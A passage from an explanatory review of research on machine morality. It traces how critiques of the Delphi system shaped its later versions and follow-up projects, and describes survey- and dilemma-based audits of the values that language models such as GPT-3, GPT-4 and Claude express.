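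These documents address part of Talat and colleagues' complaint. The values in them belong to a named company, which has given its reasons and can be criticised for them. If a chatbot's advice contradicts its company's document, a critic can say that the company has failed by its own standard. Nobody could say that about Delphi's builders, who disclaimed any standard of their own. The drawback is that a company's staff now openly choose the values, which Delphi's builders had hoped to avoid by crowdsourcing them.

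But a signed document doesn't explain why a model gave a particular answer. Both companies write in general terms and leave much to the model's judgment, and the model also learns from a huge amount of text that the company didn't write. The borrower whose letter went through a verdict system would be little better off if the system's maker had published a constitution, because she still wouldn't know what the system had concluded about her. The companies also decide what goes into the documents, though the public can object.

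*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, a much older program for advising doctors, in which author and advice were more closely connected. A professional medical ethicist trained it by judging cases, such as a patient who refuses treatment, and by rating how strongly each option served or violated four duties: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. The program then searched for a rule that fitted all her judgments and applied it to new cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so its advice approximated what one particular person would say, and a doctor who doubted it could, at least in principle, ask her.

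A chatbot company can also disown an answer, but it has to find out about it first. Its staff can't read most of what the chatbot writes, so they depend partly on complaints from users. Most participants in the trolley experiment believed the advice had made no difference to them, and people who believe that have no reason to complain.

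## How far the critiques changed the research

Since 2021, many researchers who study language models and morality have turned from training models to give moral verdicts to measuring the values that models express. Delphi's critics may deserve some of the credit, since they had attacked that kind of training. But ChatGPT came out only a year after they made their case, and it may also have contributed to the change. The wording of successive papers, the works they cite and the order in which they appeared give some evidence of what the critics changed.

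### Three versions of the Delphi paper

Delphi's builders published their paper under three titles and described the system differently each time. Talat and colleagues singled out the 2021 quotations in the table for criticism.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms* | *Can Machines Learn Morality?* | *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* |
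| Delphi | "the first unified model of descriptive ethics" | "an experimental framework" | a system "trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants" |
| The Norm Bank | "a detailed moral textbook" | "a compiled moral textbook customized for machines" | "a textbook of 1.7M crowdsourced moral judgements" |
| Authors | 10 | 15, including the philosopher Regina Rini | 18, including Rini |

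Delphi's builders also changed how they described their main result. In 2022, they wrote that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time". In the 2025 journal version, Jiang and colleagues described the same figure as the share of Delphi's predictions that "match the judgement labels annotated by crowdworkers". This removed the implication that the crowdworkers were right. They also added that they had released the Norm Bank "without necessarily endorsing the correctness" of the judgments in it.

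The builders also softened their tone about philosophy. The 2021 paper dismissed the application of ethical theories as "arbitrary and simplistic", while the 2025 paper says that AI systems struggle to apply abstract rules when moral principles conflict.

The word "textbook" remained in all three versions, despite Talat and colleagues' objection to it. The journal version concludes that language models have a limited "moral sense" and that people should teach them "with moral textbooks". This is hard to reconcile with its own description of Delphi, because a record of what some Americans think is useful as a textbook only if somebody has decided that those Americans' judgments are worth learning.

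The plainest evidence that the builders were answering their critics is a new section in the 2022 version on counterarguments "that have arisen since the release of our initial paper". It cites Talat and colleagues for the view that Delphi can't avoid prescribing, which Jiang and colleagues reject with their comparison to the World Values Survey. They also think researchers should work on moral reasoning and language understanding at the same time, whereas Jacob Eisenstein wanted them to deal with linguistic ambiguity first. They concede that people might turn a system like Delphi into a moral authority, and support regulation to prevent such misuse.

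### Changes to the model

The public influenced the retrained model, Delphi+, more than the academic critics did. The builders took 78,131 queries from the website, many of them about gender, race or other social identities, and asked at least three annotators to correct Delphi's answer to each. This produced about 200,000 new pairs of queries and answers. The journal version's examples of the queries include "black people walking towards you at night" and "mass genocide for greater good", which closely resemble questions that had embarrassed the institute in the press.

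On the human rights test, Delphi+ failed to affirm 0.68 percent of the statements, down from 1.30 percent. For people described by wealth or class, the failure rate fell from 6.07 to 2.02 percent. Performance on the Norm Bank stayed the same. These are real improvements, but they would not satisfy a critic who thinks that no machine should issue moral verdicts.

The journal version also introduced Delphi-Hybrid, which combines Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. It handles a query such as "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" in four steps:

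1. The program paraphrases the query and breaks it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each part, here negative for the first and positive for the second, along with the verdicts of any rules that apply, such as the rule against killing.
3. It links verdicts that ought to agree or that contradict each other.
4. It searches for the set of verdicts that breaks as few of these links as possible, and takes its final answer from that set.

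A person can inspect the hybrid's links and see which verdicts conflicted, which wasn't possible when Delphi answered only "it's wrong". The hybrid partly answers Allen and Karlan's complaint that the builders ignored the arguments for combining principles with examples, but it still issues verdicts, so it doesn't answer Talat and colleagues.

### A joint talk by a builder and a critic

In December 2023, Liwei Jiang, who led Delphi's design, and Zeerak Talat, first author of the best-known critique, spoke together at a workshop at EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference in Singapore. One of the organisers wrote in NLP News' *The Big Picture of AI Research* that they had invited researchers from different laboratories to reflect together on their often conflicting work.

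*On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality*, a set of slides by Jiang and Talat (2023), includes Talat's timeline of the critique. A friend asked about Delphi on 16 October 2021, two days after the website opened, and Talat tweeted about it within an hour. The co-authors first discussed a response around 20 October and released their draft on 7 November. Talat tried not to be too harsh and wanted to drop the project each time the online argument died down. Talat listed "a lot of hurt feelings" and possibly too much online discussion among the outcomes.

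Jiang called the other half of the talk "Delphi, and My Sparked Research Journey" and listed seven follow-up projects by the builders and their collaborators. Two of them used Delphi inside other programs, a direction the critics had warned about. One steers software agents in text-based games away from harmful actions, and the other helps make chatbots safer.

Three other projects deal with context, which the critics had accused Delphi of stripping away. One is ClarifyDelphi, another studies contexts that make an action more or less acceptable, and the third, NormLens, uses images to show the situation in which someone acts. The remaining two projects are Delphi-Hybrid and Value Kaleidoscope.

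The talk's outline assumed that the conflict had shaped both speakers' research and asked them how. Jiang's slides place the projects after Delphi without crediting any of them to Talat's criticism. NLP News reports that Talat and others criticised Delphi and that Jiang and others later created Value Kaleidoscope, likewise without saying that the criticism led to the new work.

### Value Kaleidoscope

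Of the seven projects, Value Kaleidoscope (Sorensen and colleagues, 2023) departs furthest from Delphi. It starts from a problem with averaging judgments that Jiang illustrated with two examples. If one person condemns lying to protect a friend's feelings because people should always be honest, and another approves because the lie helps the friend, the average of their judgments is neutral. The average is also neutral for two people who don't care whether someone wears a blue shirt, so averaging hides the moral conflict in the first case.

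Sorensen and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 list the considerations that bear on a situation instead of judging it. For driving 50 miles an hour over the speed limit to get one's wife to hospital, the list includes her well-being and the duty to protect one's family as reasons for the act, and safety and respect for the law as reasons against it. From about 31,000 situations submitted by users, they collected roughly 98,000 values, 49,000 rights and 72,000 duties. Human annotators judged 91 percent of these correct.

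They then used the collection to train Kaleido, a smaller model built on the same kind of base model as Delphi. Given a situation such as biking to work instead of driving, the system generates more considerations than it will keep. It scores each one for relevance, giving "be environmentally responsible" 0.99 and "non-discrimination" 0.04, and drops the low-scoring ones. It also removes near-duplicates, such as "contribute to a cleaner environment". For each remaining consideration, Kaleido estimates the probability that it supports the act, opposes it or could go either way.

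Because GPT-4 supplied the values, Sorensen and colleagues also asked 613 people from varied backgrounds whether they agreed with them and whether their own perspective was missing. Respondents agreed 83 percent of the time, and this overall rate did not differ significantly between groups, though the groups did disagree about a few values. Liberals were 78 percent more likely than conservatives to agree that efficiency can count in favour of redistributing rich people's land, and conservatives were 63 percent more likely than liberals to agree that personal responsibility can count against giving people things for free.

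The study is weak evidence that GPT-4's list covers everyone's values, because participants were reacting to considerations GPT-4 had already selected. Agreeing that honesty matters when somebody lies is easier than noticing what a list has left out. Jiang and Talat acknowledge in their slides that the data may contain GPT-4's biases and, because it is in English, probably fits English-speaking countries better.

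Talat and colleagues had objected to averaging moral judgments and to issuing verdicts. Value Kaleidoscope does neither, and states that its "goal is not to output judgment". One of Talat's slides cites the paper, so Talat evidently thought it relevant to the dispute. But the idea had other sources. Philosophers had long argued that some values conflict and can't be reduced to a single measure, and the philosopher John Tasioulas co-wrote the paper. Someone could also still produce a verdict from Kaleido, the paper's model, by adding up the supporting and opposing considerations it lists.

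### Moral questionnaires for Delphi

Other researchers measured Delphi without trying to improve it. Kathleen Fraser, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Esma Balkır of Canada's National Research Council gave it three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views. They wanted to know "what – and whose – moral views" Delphi expressed, not whether it was morally correct. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* presented their results at a workshop on trustworthy language technology in July 2022.

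The first questionnaire measures how far people base morality on autonomy (individual rights and freedoms), community (duties and hierarchy) or divinity (purity and religious authority). People normally answer on a seven-point scale, but Delphi could only classify statements as good, bad or neutral, so the researchers wrote ten prompts for each of the 44 items. Half asked whether a kind of action was right or wrong, and half asked whether some fact about it was morally relevant. An answer that agreed with the item earned one point, and a neutral answer earned half a point. Delphi scored highest on autonomy, then divinity, then community. The researchers note that Americans, especially younger ones, also rely mainly on autonomy.

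The second questionnaire, based on moral foundations theory, measures concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Part of it asks people how much they agree with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history". In early trials, Delphi agreed with every statement and disagreed with almost every direct negation, so its answers didn't show which foundations it weighted most. The researchers added milder opposites, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history", and awarded points when Delphi rejected those as well. Care and fairness then scored highest and loyalty lowest. In North America, people who call themselves liberal tend to put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives generally put more weight on the other three than liberals do.

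The third questionnaire measures two parts of utilitarianism. Delphi's answers fully supported counting everyone's well-being equally, but never supported harming someone for the greater good. This seems to contradict its earlier answers, which approved of killing one person to save 100 and of genocide that created jobs. The updates to the website may explain part of the difference, because the researchers could reach Delphi only through its public page. Delphi may also have rejected harm in general statements but accepted it when a visitor mentioned a particular benefit. If so, a questionnaire can describe the principles a model's answers support without predicting its verdicts on cases.

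Overall, Delphi's answers were consistent with what the researchers knew about the people who had labelled its data. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* also shows unusually directly where its ideas came from. It cites Talat and colleagues for the idea that averaging across annotators might make Delphi's principles inconsistent. But its main question came from Delphi's builders, who had published an article after the launch asking which moral principles AI systems implicitly learn during training. So the builders were themselves calling for measurement while they continued to improve Delphi's verdicts.

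### Delphi on American politics

A year later, Jonathan Rystrøm of the Oxford Internet Institute tested Delphi on political questions in *Apolitical Intelligence?*. He took questions on social issues from ISideWith, a website that millions of Americans have used to find out which party they agree with, and turned each into a statement, such as "Hate speech should be protected under the First Amendment". He then used GPT-3.5 to write variations so that his results wouldn't depend on one wording.

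His first test was whether Delphi was less certain about questions on which people were more divided. If a share *p* of the website's users answers yes and the rest answer no, he measured how contested the question is as

4*p*(1 − *p*),

which is 1 for an even split and 0.36 when 90 percent agree. He measured Delphi's uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities for "yes", "no" and "neutral", which is 0 when Delphi is certain and 1 (after scaling) when it finds all three equally likely.

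Rystrøm found no relation between how certain Delphi was about a question and how much Americans agreed on it (*p* = 0.37), because Delphi was highly certain about most questions. The Norm Bank has many labels that each came from a single worker, and these could in principle have taught Delphi how divided people are. Delphi apparently hadn't learned that for these political questions, perhaps because few of its training items were about politics.

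Rystrøm's second test compared Delphi with supporters of different parties. He defined alignment on a question as

1 − |*y*(group) − *y*(Delphi)|,

where *y* is the share of yes answers in the group, or Delphi's probability of yes. If Delphi gives yes a probability of 0.9 and 40 percent of a party's supporters agree, the alignment is 0.5. Compared with the website's users as a whole, Democrats scored 0.11 higher and Republicans 0.14 lower. Eight of the 12 parties differed significantly from the overall figure.

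Delphi was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, by about 25 percentage points. A likely cause, mentioned in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, is that Mechanical Turk tends to attract a higher proportion of Democrats and liberals than the population has, though nobody had recorded the politics of the workers behind Delphi's data. The gap between the parties is more informative than the fact that some party matched Delphi better than the whole population did. When a model answers with near certainty, the population's alignment is roughly a weighted average of the parties' alignments, so some party almost has to score above it.

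Rystrøm cites Talat and colleagues on Delphi's faults, but his introduction starts with ChatGPT. Conservatives were calling the new chatbots "woke", other critics accused them of perpetuating bias, and OpenAI said it trained its models to be neutral. Santy and colleagues published their comparison of Delphi with volunteers around the world in the same year as Rystrøm's paper.

### Measurement before Delphi

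The critics can't have caused the start of this research, because some of it is older than Delphi. In *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Moral Choices* (2019), Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues tested whether a model that had learned from ordinary text had picked up moral distinctions from it. Their method, the Moral Choice Machine, takes a question *q*, such as "Should I kill people?", and compares it with two answers, *a* ("Yes, I should") and *b* ("No, I should not"). The model represents each sentence as a list of numbers, and the score is

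cos(*q*, *a*) − cos(*q*, *b*),

where the cosine measures how similar two of these lists are. A negative score means that the question is closer to "no".

Schramowski and colleagues later found a "moral direction" in the internal representations of models such as BERT and GPT-3. A phrase's position along this direction agreed well with people's ratings of how acceptable the act was. Hämmerl and colleagues extended the method to several languages in 2022, but it remained unclear whether models of different languages had learned different norms.

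Talat and colleagues knew the earlier studies and described Delphi as part of a "shift from measurement and classification to generation". On this account, the researchers who audited Delphi were partly returning to what others had done before 2021. The critics had also accepted that a representative collection of judgments might help describe a population's moral views, if researchers justified the method by comparing it with surveys and other established methods.

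But the earlier studies mostly tested whether text contained human-like moral distinctions, while the audits of Delphi examined whose morality the model reflected, which is close to the critics' complaints about the crowdworkers. If the critics affected how researchers measured models, it was probably by making it harder to treat "human" judgment as a single thing. Even this change had other causes, since researchers had already been studying prejudice in language models and disagreement among annotators.

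The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave researchers another reason to turn to measurement. So many people consult general chatbots that the values these models express are an obvious subject for research. Researchers outside the company that made a chatbot usually can't retrain it, but they can question it. The release can't explain the questionnaire study, which appeared six months earlier, but it probably accounts for much of the later growth in measurement research.

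### What citations and statements can prove

A citation suggests that researchers knew of a work, but it doesn't show that the work changed what they wrote. The builders cited Talat and colleagues in 2022 mainly to disagree with them. Researchers also cite critics because a reviewer asked them to, or because a paper on a disputed topic looks incomplete without them. And a critique can influence research without being cited, as when someone drops a claim after an argument on Twitter.

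Authors' own statements are better evidence of their motives, but people don't always know what changed their minds. Both speakers at a talk about a disagreement also have some reason to call the disagreement fruitful. The narrower wording of the journal version could be partly due to Talat and colleagues, the journal's reviewers, Rini and the other new authors, or two more years of thought. Drafts and reviewers' reports from those years might show which of these influenced it.

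Dates are most useful for ruling out explanations. For example, the website's comparison feature seems to have disappeared more than two weeks before Talat and colleagues released their draft, which would rule out the draft as the cause. The feature was more likely removed because of the offensive comparisons people had shared, although Talat's tweet from 16 October could have added to the pressure to remove it.

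The best-documented case of academic influence is ClarifyDelphi, which cites Talat and colleagues on context and describes a program designed to ask for it. But the idea might also have come from watching visitors reverse Delphi's verdicts by adding a few words.

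## Measuring the values of general language models with surveys and dilemmas

Talat and colleagues wanted researchers to check recorded moral judgments against surveys. Much of the research on general language models now starts from the surveys. Researchers ask a model the survey questions and compare its answers with people's answers. Such a study is a value audit. It describes which values a model's outputs express and whose values they resemble, without scoring the outputs as correct.

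### From a survey question to a similarity score

Most value audits follow four steps:

1. The researchers choose an instrument, such as an opinion poll, a psychological questionnaire or a set of dilemmas.
2. They turn each item into a prompt. A multiple-choice question can usually stay as it is, with a letter for each option. Older models that only complete text need a sentence with a gap in it, or one to finish.
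3. They record the model's answer as a set of probabilities. If the developer gives access to them, the researchers read off how likely the model is to continue with "A", "B" and so on, ignore every other continuation, and rescale the rest to add up to 100 percent. Otherwise they ask the same question many times and count the answers.
4. They compare these probabilities with the shares of people who chose each option, in a whole population or in a group such as people over 65.

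A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a survey question, whereas a person gives only one answer. If the model gives "agree" a probability of 60 percent, researchers can compare it with a population in which 60 percent of people agree. Treating one model as a population is odd, but it lets researchers check whether the model reproduces people's disagreements as well as their most common answer.

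The comparison needs a measure of distance. Imagine a poll that asks how much people worry about something, with the options "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not at all". People choose them 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the time, and the model always picks "not much", the third option. The earth mover's distance treats each set of answers as piles of earth and asks how much earth has to move, and how far, to turn one set into the other. Here 40 percent has to move two steps, 30 percent one step and 10 percent one step, while 20 percent is already in place:

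0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.2 steps.

The largest possible distance on a four-point item is 3 steps, which occurs when all the people are at one end of the scale and the model is at the other. Dividing 1.2 by 3 gives 0.4, so the similarity is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. An audit then averages the similarities over all its questions.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, chose this measure because it accounts for the order of the options. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all". Many other measures would score both models as equally wrong.

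The measure also has a less obvious property. The table shows how different models would score against the same group of people.

| What the model does | Distance in steps | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always picks the second option | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Always picks the third option | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| Always picks the fourth option | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Picks each option equally often | 0.5 | 0.83 |

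A model that answers at random scores higher on similarity than any model that always gives the same answer to a question, even if that answer is the most popular one. A high similarity score can therefore mean either that a model's answers reflect what people think or that they are random.

### American opinion polls

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 Pew Research Center polls conducted in the United States. It has 1,498 questions on subjects from guns to personal relationships, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The team put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Some were trained only to predict text from the internet, while others were also trained to follow instructions or give answers that human raters preferred.

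All nine models matched the American public less closely than even the least typical of the 60 groups did. Most of the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

Training on human feedback seemed to make the match worse. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the most recent of its models in the study, usually gave one option a probability above 99 percent, including approval of Joe Biden. Its similarity was 0.72 to liberals and 0.66 to very conservative people. That difference is less than a fifth of a step on a four-point question, but it is an average over many questions that have little to do with ideology. On contentious topics, Santurkar and colleagues found that the model's answers came close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates. The answers left out the less common views among liberals, so they represented even liberals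 badly.

The models without this training looked more representative, but part of their advantage may come from the property shown in the table. Ada, one of the smallest models, was the best match to every ideological and income group. When the team told the models which group to imitate, most of the others moved closer to that group, but ada didn't. One would expect both results from a model whose answers hardly depended on the question.

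Telling a model which group to imitate usually brought its answers closer to that group's, but by a similar amount for every group, so a model that had represented some groups worse than others still did. The team tested this with 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, describing each group in three ways and keeping whichever description worked best. The models' leanings also changed with the topic. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were liberal on most subjects but closer to conservatives on religion.

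All the models poorly represented people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. OpenAI had reported that almost none of the people who rated answers for an earlier model were over 65, and the groups its models resembled most also matched those raters. Critics of Delphi had raised the same problem with its crowdworkers. Santurkar and colleagues don't conclude that the raters were the cause, because OpenAI hadn't published who rated answers for the models it was selling.

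OpinionQA does not mark answers as right or wrong. "Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?", the paper that introduced it, calls it a probe and warns developers not to train models for a higher score, since a model that matched a population exactly would also match its racism. OpinionQA also compares full distributions of answers and names the group behind each one, so it preserves disagreements that a majority label would hide.

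### Values in other languages and countries

Work on other countries had begun earlier, with simpler models. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, asked whether a model that learns a language also picks up the values of the people who speak it. They took 24 questions from the psychologist Geert Hofstede's survey of national cultures and 238 from the World Values Survey, and rewrote each as a sentence with a gap. For "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ...", the score was

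log *p*("important") − log *p*("unimportant").

They machine-translated the sentences into 13 languages, including Greek, Tagalog and Korean, each spoken mainly in one country. If three multilingual models (mBERT, XLM and XLM-R) had absorbed people's values, the countries' ranking by model score should have resembled their ranking in the surveys.

The three models gave different answers in different languages, but none of the correlations with the surveys was statistically significant. With only 13 countries, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. For the survey's questions on ethical values, though, the correlations were 0.04, −0.02 and 0.03, so there was little sign of even a moderate relationship.

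Arora and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the training data. A small and unrepresentative group of people writes Wikipedia in each language, and people with internet access are overrepresented on the web as a whole. The researchers' scoring method may also contribute, because the score depends partly on how common the two words are. If the Greek word for "unimportant" were rare, Greece would get a high score on any sentence that used that pair of words.

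They didn't treat any country's values as the correct ones. Citing Talat and colleagues, they warned that a model could impose one set of norms on people who don't share it. But they didn't recommend that models simply copy each country's survey results, since some widespread values harm part of the population.

Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, used models trained mostly on English and put the country into the prompt. They compared how likely a model was to end "In [country], getting a divorce is ..." with "always justifiable" and with "never justifiable". For each topic and country, the moral score was the average, over five such pairs of endings, of

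log [*p*(approving ending) / *p*(disapproving ending)].

"Knowledge of Cultural Moral Norms in Large Language Models" compared language models' moral scores with the World Values Survey's figures for 19 topics in 55 countries, and with a Pew survey of eight topics in 40 countries. GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.85 with the moral ratings of English speakers when the prompt named no country. When the prompt named a country, the correlation was 0.41 for the World Values Survey and 0.50 for the Pew survey. All the models matched the surveys more closely for rich Western countries than for others.

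Even these modest correlations may overstate how well the models capture differences between countries. Each correlation pools topics and countries, and nearly everyone disapproves of some topics, such as violence against other people, much more than others. A model that gave each topic the same score in every country would therefore still get a positive correlation.

For countries outside the rich West, GPT-3 rated political violence, suicide and a man beating his wife as more acceptable than people there had said. For rich Western countries, it rated homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage as less acceptable than people there had. It was also wrong about how controversial topics are worldwide, treating stealing as more controversial than abortion.

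Training GPT-2 on the surveys raised its correlation with held-back parts of the World Values Survey from 0.27 to 0.83, but lowered its correlation with English speakers' ratings from 0.80 to about 0.71. The survey correlation improved less when the researchers held back whole topics (0.51) than when they held back whole countries (0.76). That fits the suspicion about pooling, since a model can do well on an unseen country by learning what people generally think of each topic.

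Ramezani and Xu state that language models should not prescribe ethics. Their method makes that position easier to keep than Delphi's did, because naming Vietnam in a prompt makes clear whose norms the answer is meant to describe. A high score shows that the model predicted well what Vietnamese people said, but not whether they were right. Ramezani and Xu concede that they reduced each country to its average, and cite Talat and colleagues on that fault.

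### Answering as someone from Russia

The same year, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) extended the method of OpinionQA to global opinion in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, and used it to test one of Anthropic's own models.

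Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence used as a reward in training ClarifyDelphi. It ignores the order of the options and tends to give lower scores than the earth mover's distance does. The model in the worked example would score about 0.22 instead of 0.6, so the two projects' scores aren't directly comparable.

When the prompt didn't mention a country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. Anthropic had trained it partly on written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. But most of its training text was in English, and most of the people who had rated its answers were North Americans.

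The model was also far more certain than people are. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, it gave the economy a probability of just over 1 percent, while 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of people in Turkey and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

The researchers then put the questions again with the words "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" They tried six countries, and the model's answers generally became most similar to those of the country it was told to represent. On individual questions, the results could be much worse than this suggests. One question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable:

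| | "Morally unacceptable" |
|---|---|
| Americans | about 31% |
| Russians | about 31% |
| The model, with no country named | 0.8% |
| The model, answering as someone from Russia | 73.9% |

When the model answered as a Russian, it gave "morally acceptable" a probability of only 0.5 percent, although 42 percent of Russians had chosen it. It cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity to explain its answer. The model's answers can evidently become more similar to Russians' answers on average while still misrepresenting most Russians on a particular moral question.

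Changing the language had less effect than naming the country. When the team asked the questions in Russian, the answers still resembled those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans more than those of Russians. In one case, the two methods gave opposite results. When the team asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model's answer was that the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests, which was also the view of 57 percent of people in Turkey. The model's answer supported the right to make such calls when the team asked the same question in Turkish without naming the country, as a person in Ankara might.

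The audit by Durmus and colleagues shows which countries a model resembles, which makes it a good answer to the charge that builders present a narrow group's morals as everyone's. The researchers make no claim about how closely a model should match any country, and the audit doesn't settle what a developer should do about a question on which Russians and Americans disagree, or on which Russians disagree with each other.

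### Moral foundations

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 and Google's PaLM the 30-item moral foundations questionnaire, which Fraser's team had already used on Delphi. The questionnaire focuses more on morality than opinion polls do, and gives a person a score from 0 to 5 on each of five foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity).

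The team asked each question 50 times and kept the most common answer. They then added up the differences between a model's five scores and the average scores of different groups, including American and South Korean students and visitors to a psychology website. Most of the models scored closest to conservatives. For the version of GPT-3 they call DaVinci2, the total difference was 1.23 from conservative visitors to the website and 4.03 from liberal ones.

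This conflicts with OpinionQA, where text-davinci-002, apparently the same model, was slightly closer to liberals. The conflict may arise because conservatives score similarly on all five foundations, whereas liberals score higher on care and fairness. Suppose liberals scored 4 on care and fairness and 2 on the others, and conservatives scored 3 on everything. A model that answered every item with a 3 would match the conservatives perfectly and differ from the liberals by a total of 5 points, even though its answers showed no political leaning. DaVinci2's scores were fairly even across the foundations.

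Abdulhai and colleagues also tested whether the scores were stable by putting 50 random snippets of dialogue from books before the questions. The scores for fairness and loyalty barely changed, while those for care and authority varied more. Telling DaVinci2 "You are politically conservative" made its answers less like those of real conservatives, mainly because it gave less weight to fairness. The researchers suspect that it had learned a caricature of conservatism, much as Anthropic's model seems to have learned one of Russians.

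Abdulhai and colleagues then asked the model to donate to the charity Save the Children. It offered about $145 on average after the prompt "You would sacrifice yourself for your country", which raised its loyalty score, and about $88 after "You do not like to cause harm", which raised its care score. They take this as evidence that a model's moral scores are connected with its behaviour on other tasks. The experiment shows that a prompt can change both, but not that a model's scores without such a prompt predict its behaviour. The prompt about being conservative cut the average donation to $24, even though the prompts that raised loyalty and authority, which conservatives value more than liberals do, both led to larger donations than no prompt did.

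The questionnaire has no correct profile, so the audit doesn't show which foundations a model should favour. It partly addresses the complaint that builders don't state which values they put into their systems, since outsiders can at least estimate the values those systems express. However, the team kept only the most common of 50 answers, which discards much the same information as a majority label does.

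### Dilemmas with and without an obvious answer

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, described situations and asked models to choose between two actions, because people can endorse a value on a questionnaire and still act against it. Their survey, MoralChoice, has 687 situations with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 with no obvious answer, such as whether to help a dying mother end her life. They based the situations on Bernard Gert's moral rules, which Delphi-Hybrid also uses, and used OpenAI's models to write most of the situations.

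Their main contribution is a way to tell apart three things that a single answer mixes together: which action a model prefers, how uncertain it is, and whether its choice survives a change of wording. They put each situation to 28 models in six versions, made from three styles of question and two orders of the actions, and sampled several answers to each version. From these they calculated:

- The preference, which is the probability of each action averaged over the six versions.
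- The uncertainty, which is the entropy of the answers within each version (from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even split), again averaged over the six.
- The consistency, which is 1 minus the average divergence between the answers to each version and the overall average. It is 1 when the wording makes no difference.

If *p*₁ to *p*₆ are the probabilities for the six versions and *p̄* is their average, the quantities are related by

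*H*(*p̄*) = average of *H*(*p*₁), …, *H*(*p*₆) + (1 − consistency),

where *H* is the entropy. A model's overall indecision is therefore the sum of real uncertainty and sensitivity to wording. Three imaginary models show why the division matters.

| What the model does | Preference for action 1 | Uncertainty | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks action 1 in every version | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 1 | 1 |
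| Picks whichever action comes first | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Only the last two columns distinguish a model that answers at random from one that picks whichever option comes first, the weakness Oh and Demberg found in Llama 2.

In the obvious cases, most of the models chose the action that people prefer, but several of the smallest did not do so reliably. OpenAI's small models were certain of their answers but changed them with the order of the options. The small models from Google and the BigScience project were uncertain, though their answers stayed consistent. Some larger models chose wrongly in cases about games, with at least seven of the 28 strongly preferring to fake a foul in basketball or to deal themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck.

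In the cases without an obvious answer, Scherrer and colleagues expected models to be undecided, and most were. But seven models, including GPT-4 and two of Anthropic's early Claude models, usually had a clear preference, with an average split of about 80 to 20. GPT-4, the two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to agree, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. All four refused to help the dying mother and chose to continue a revolution against an oppressive regime even though people would die.

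The researchers suspect that training on human preferences produced this agreement, but they didn't test the idea. Whatever the cause, someone who put such a dilemma to chatbots from three different companies might have taken their agreement for independent confirmation.

MoralChoice leaves the 680 difficult cases unscored, which answers the objection that a system that gives moral verdicts imposes one view where people reasonably differ. It also gives more attention to the problem of rewording than most audits do. In the other half of the survey, a majority of three annotators decided which cases were obvious enough to keep, a method the critics would recognise. This use of a majority is more defensible because the cases that the annotators found ambiguous were dropped rather than labelled.

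### Audits since 2023

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, but researchers have kept using the instruments. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) repeatedly gives models a newer, 36-item version of the moral foundations questionnaire in different cultural contexts. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) continues the line of work that began with Delphi, and cites the studies by Fraser's team and by Abdulhai and colleagues.

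*Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses a Norwegian version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with answers from 1,282 people in Norway for comparison. On a scale from 6 to 36, they scored 5 to 7 points lower on loyalty, authority and purity than on care and fairness. A model that gave the same answer to every item would therefore not score like an average Norwegian, though it might score like an American conservative.

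Other audits do without questionnaires and infer a model's values from the choices it makes or from what it writes in real conversations.

Sensitivity to wording is the early finding best supported by later work. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review mostly of studies from 2024, cites further evidence of low moral consistency and of a gap between the principles models state and the judgments they make. Oh and Demberg's results suggest the same.

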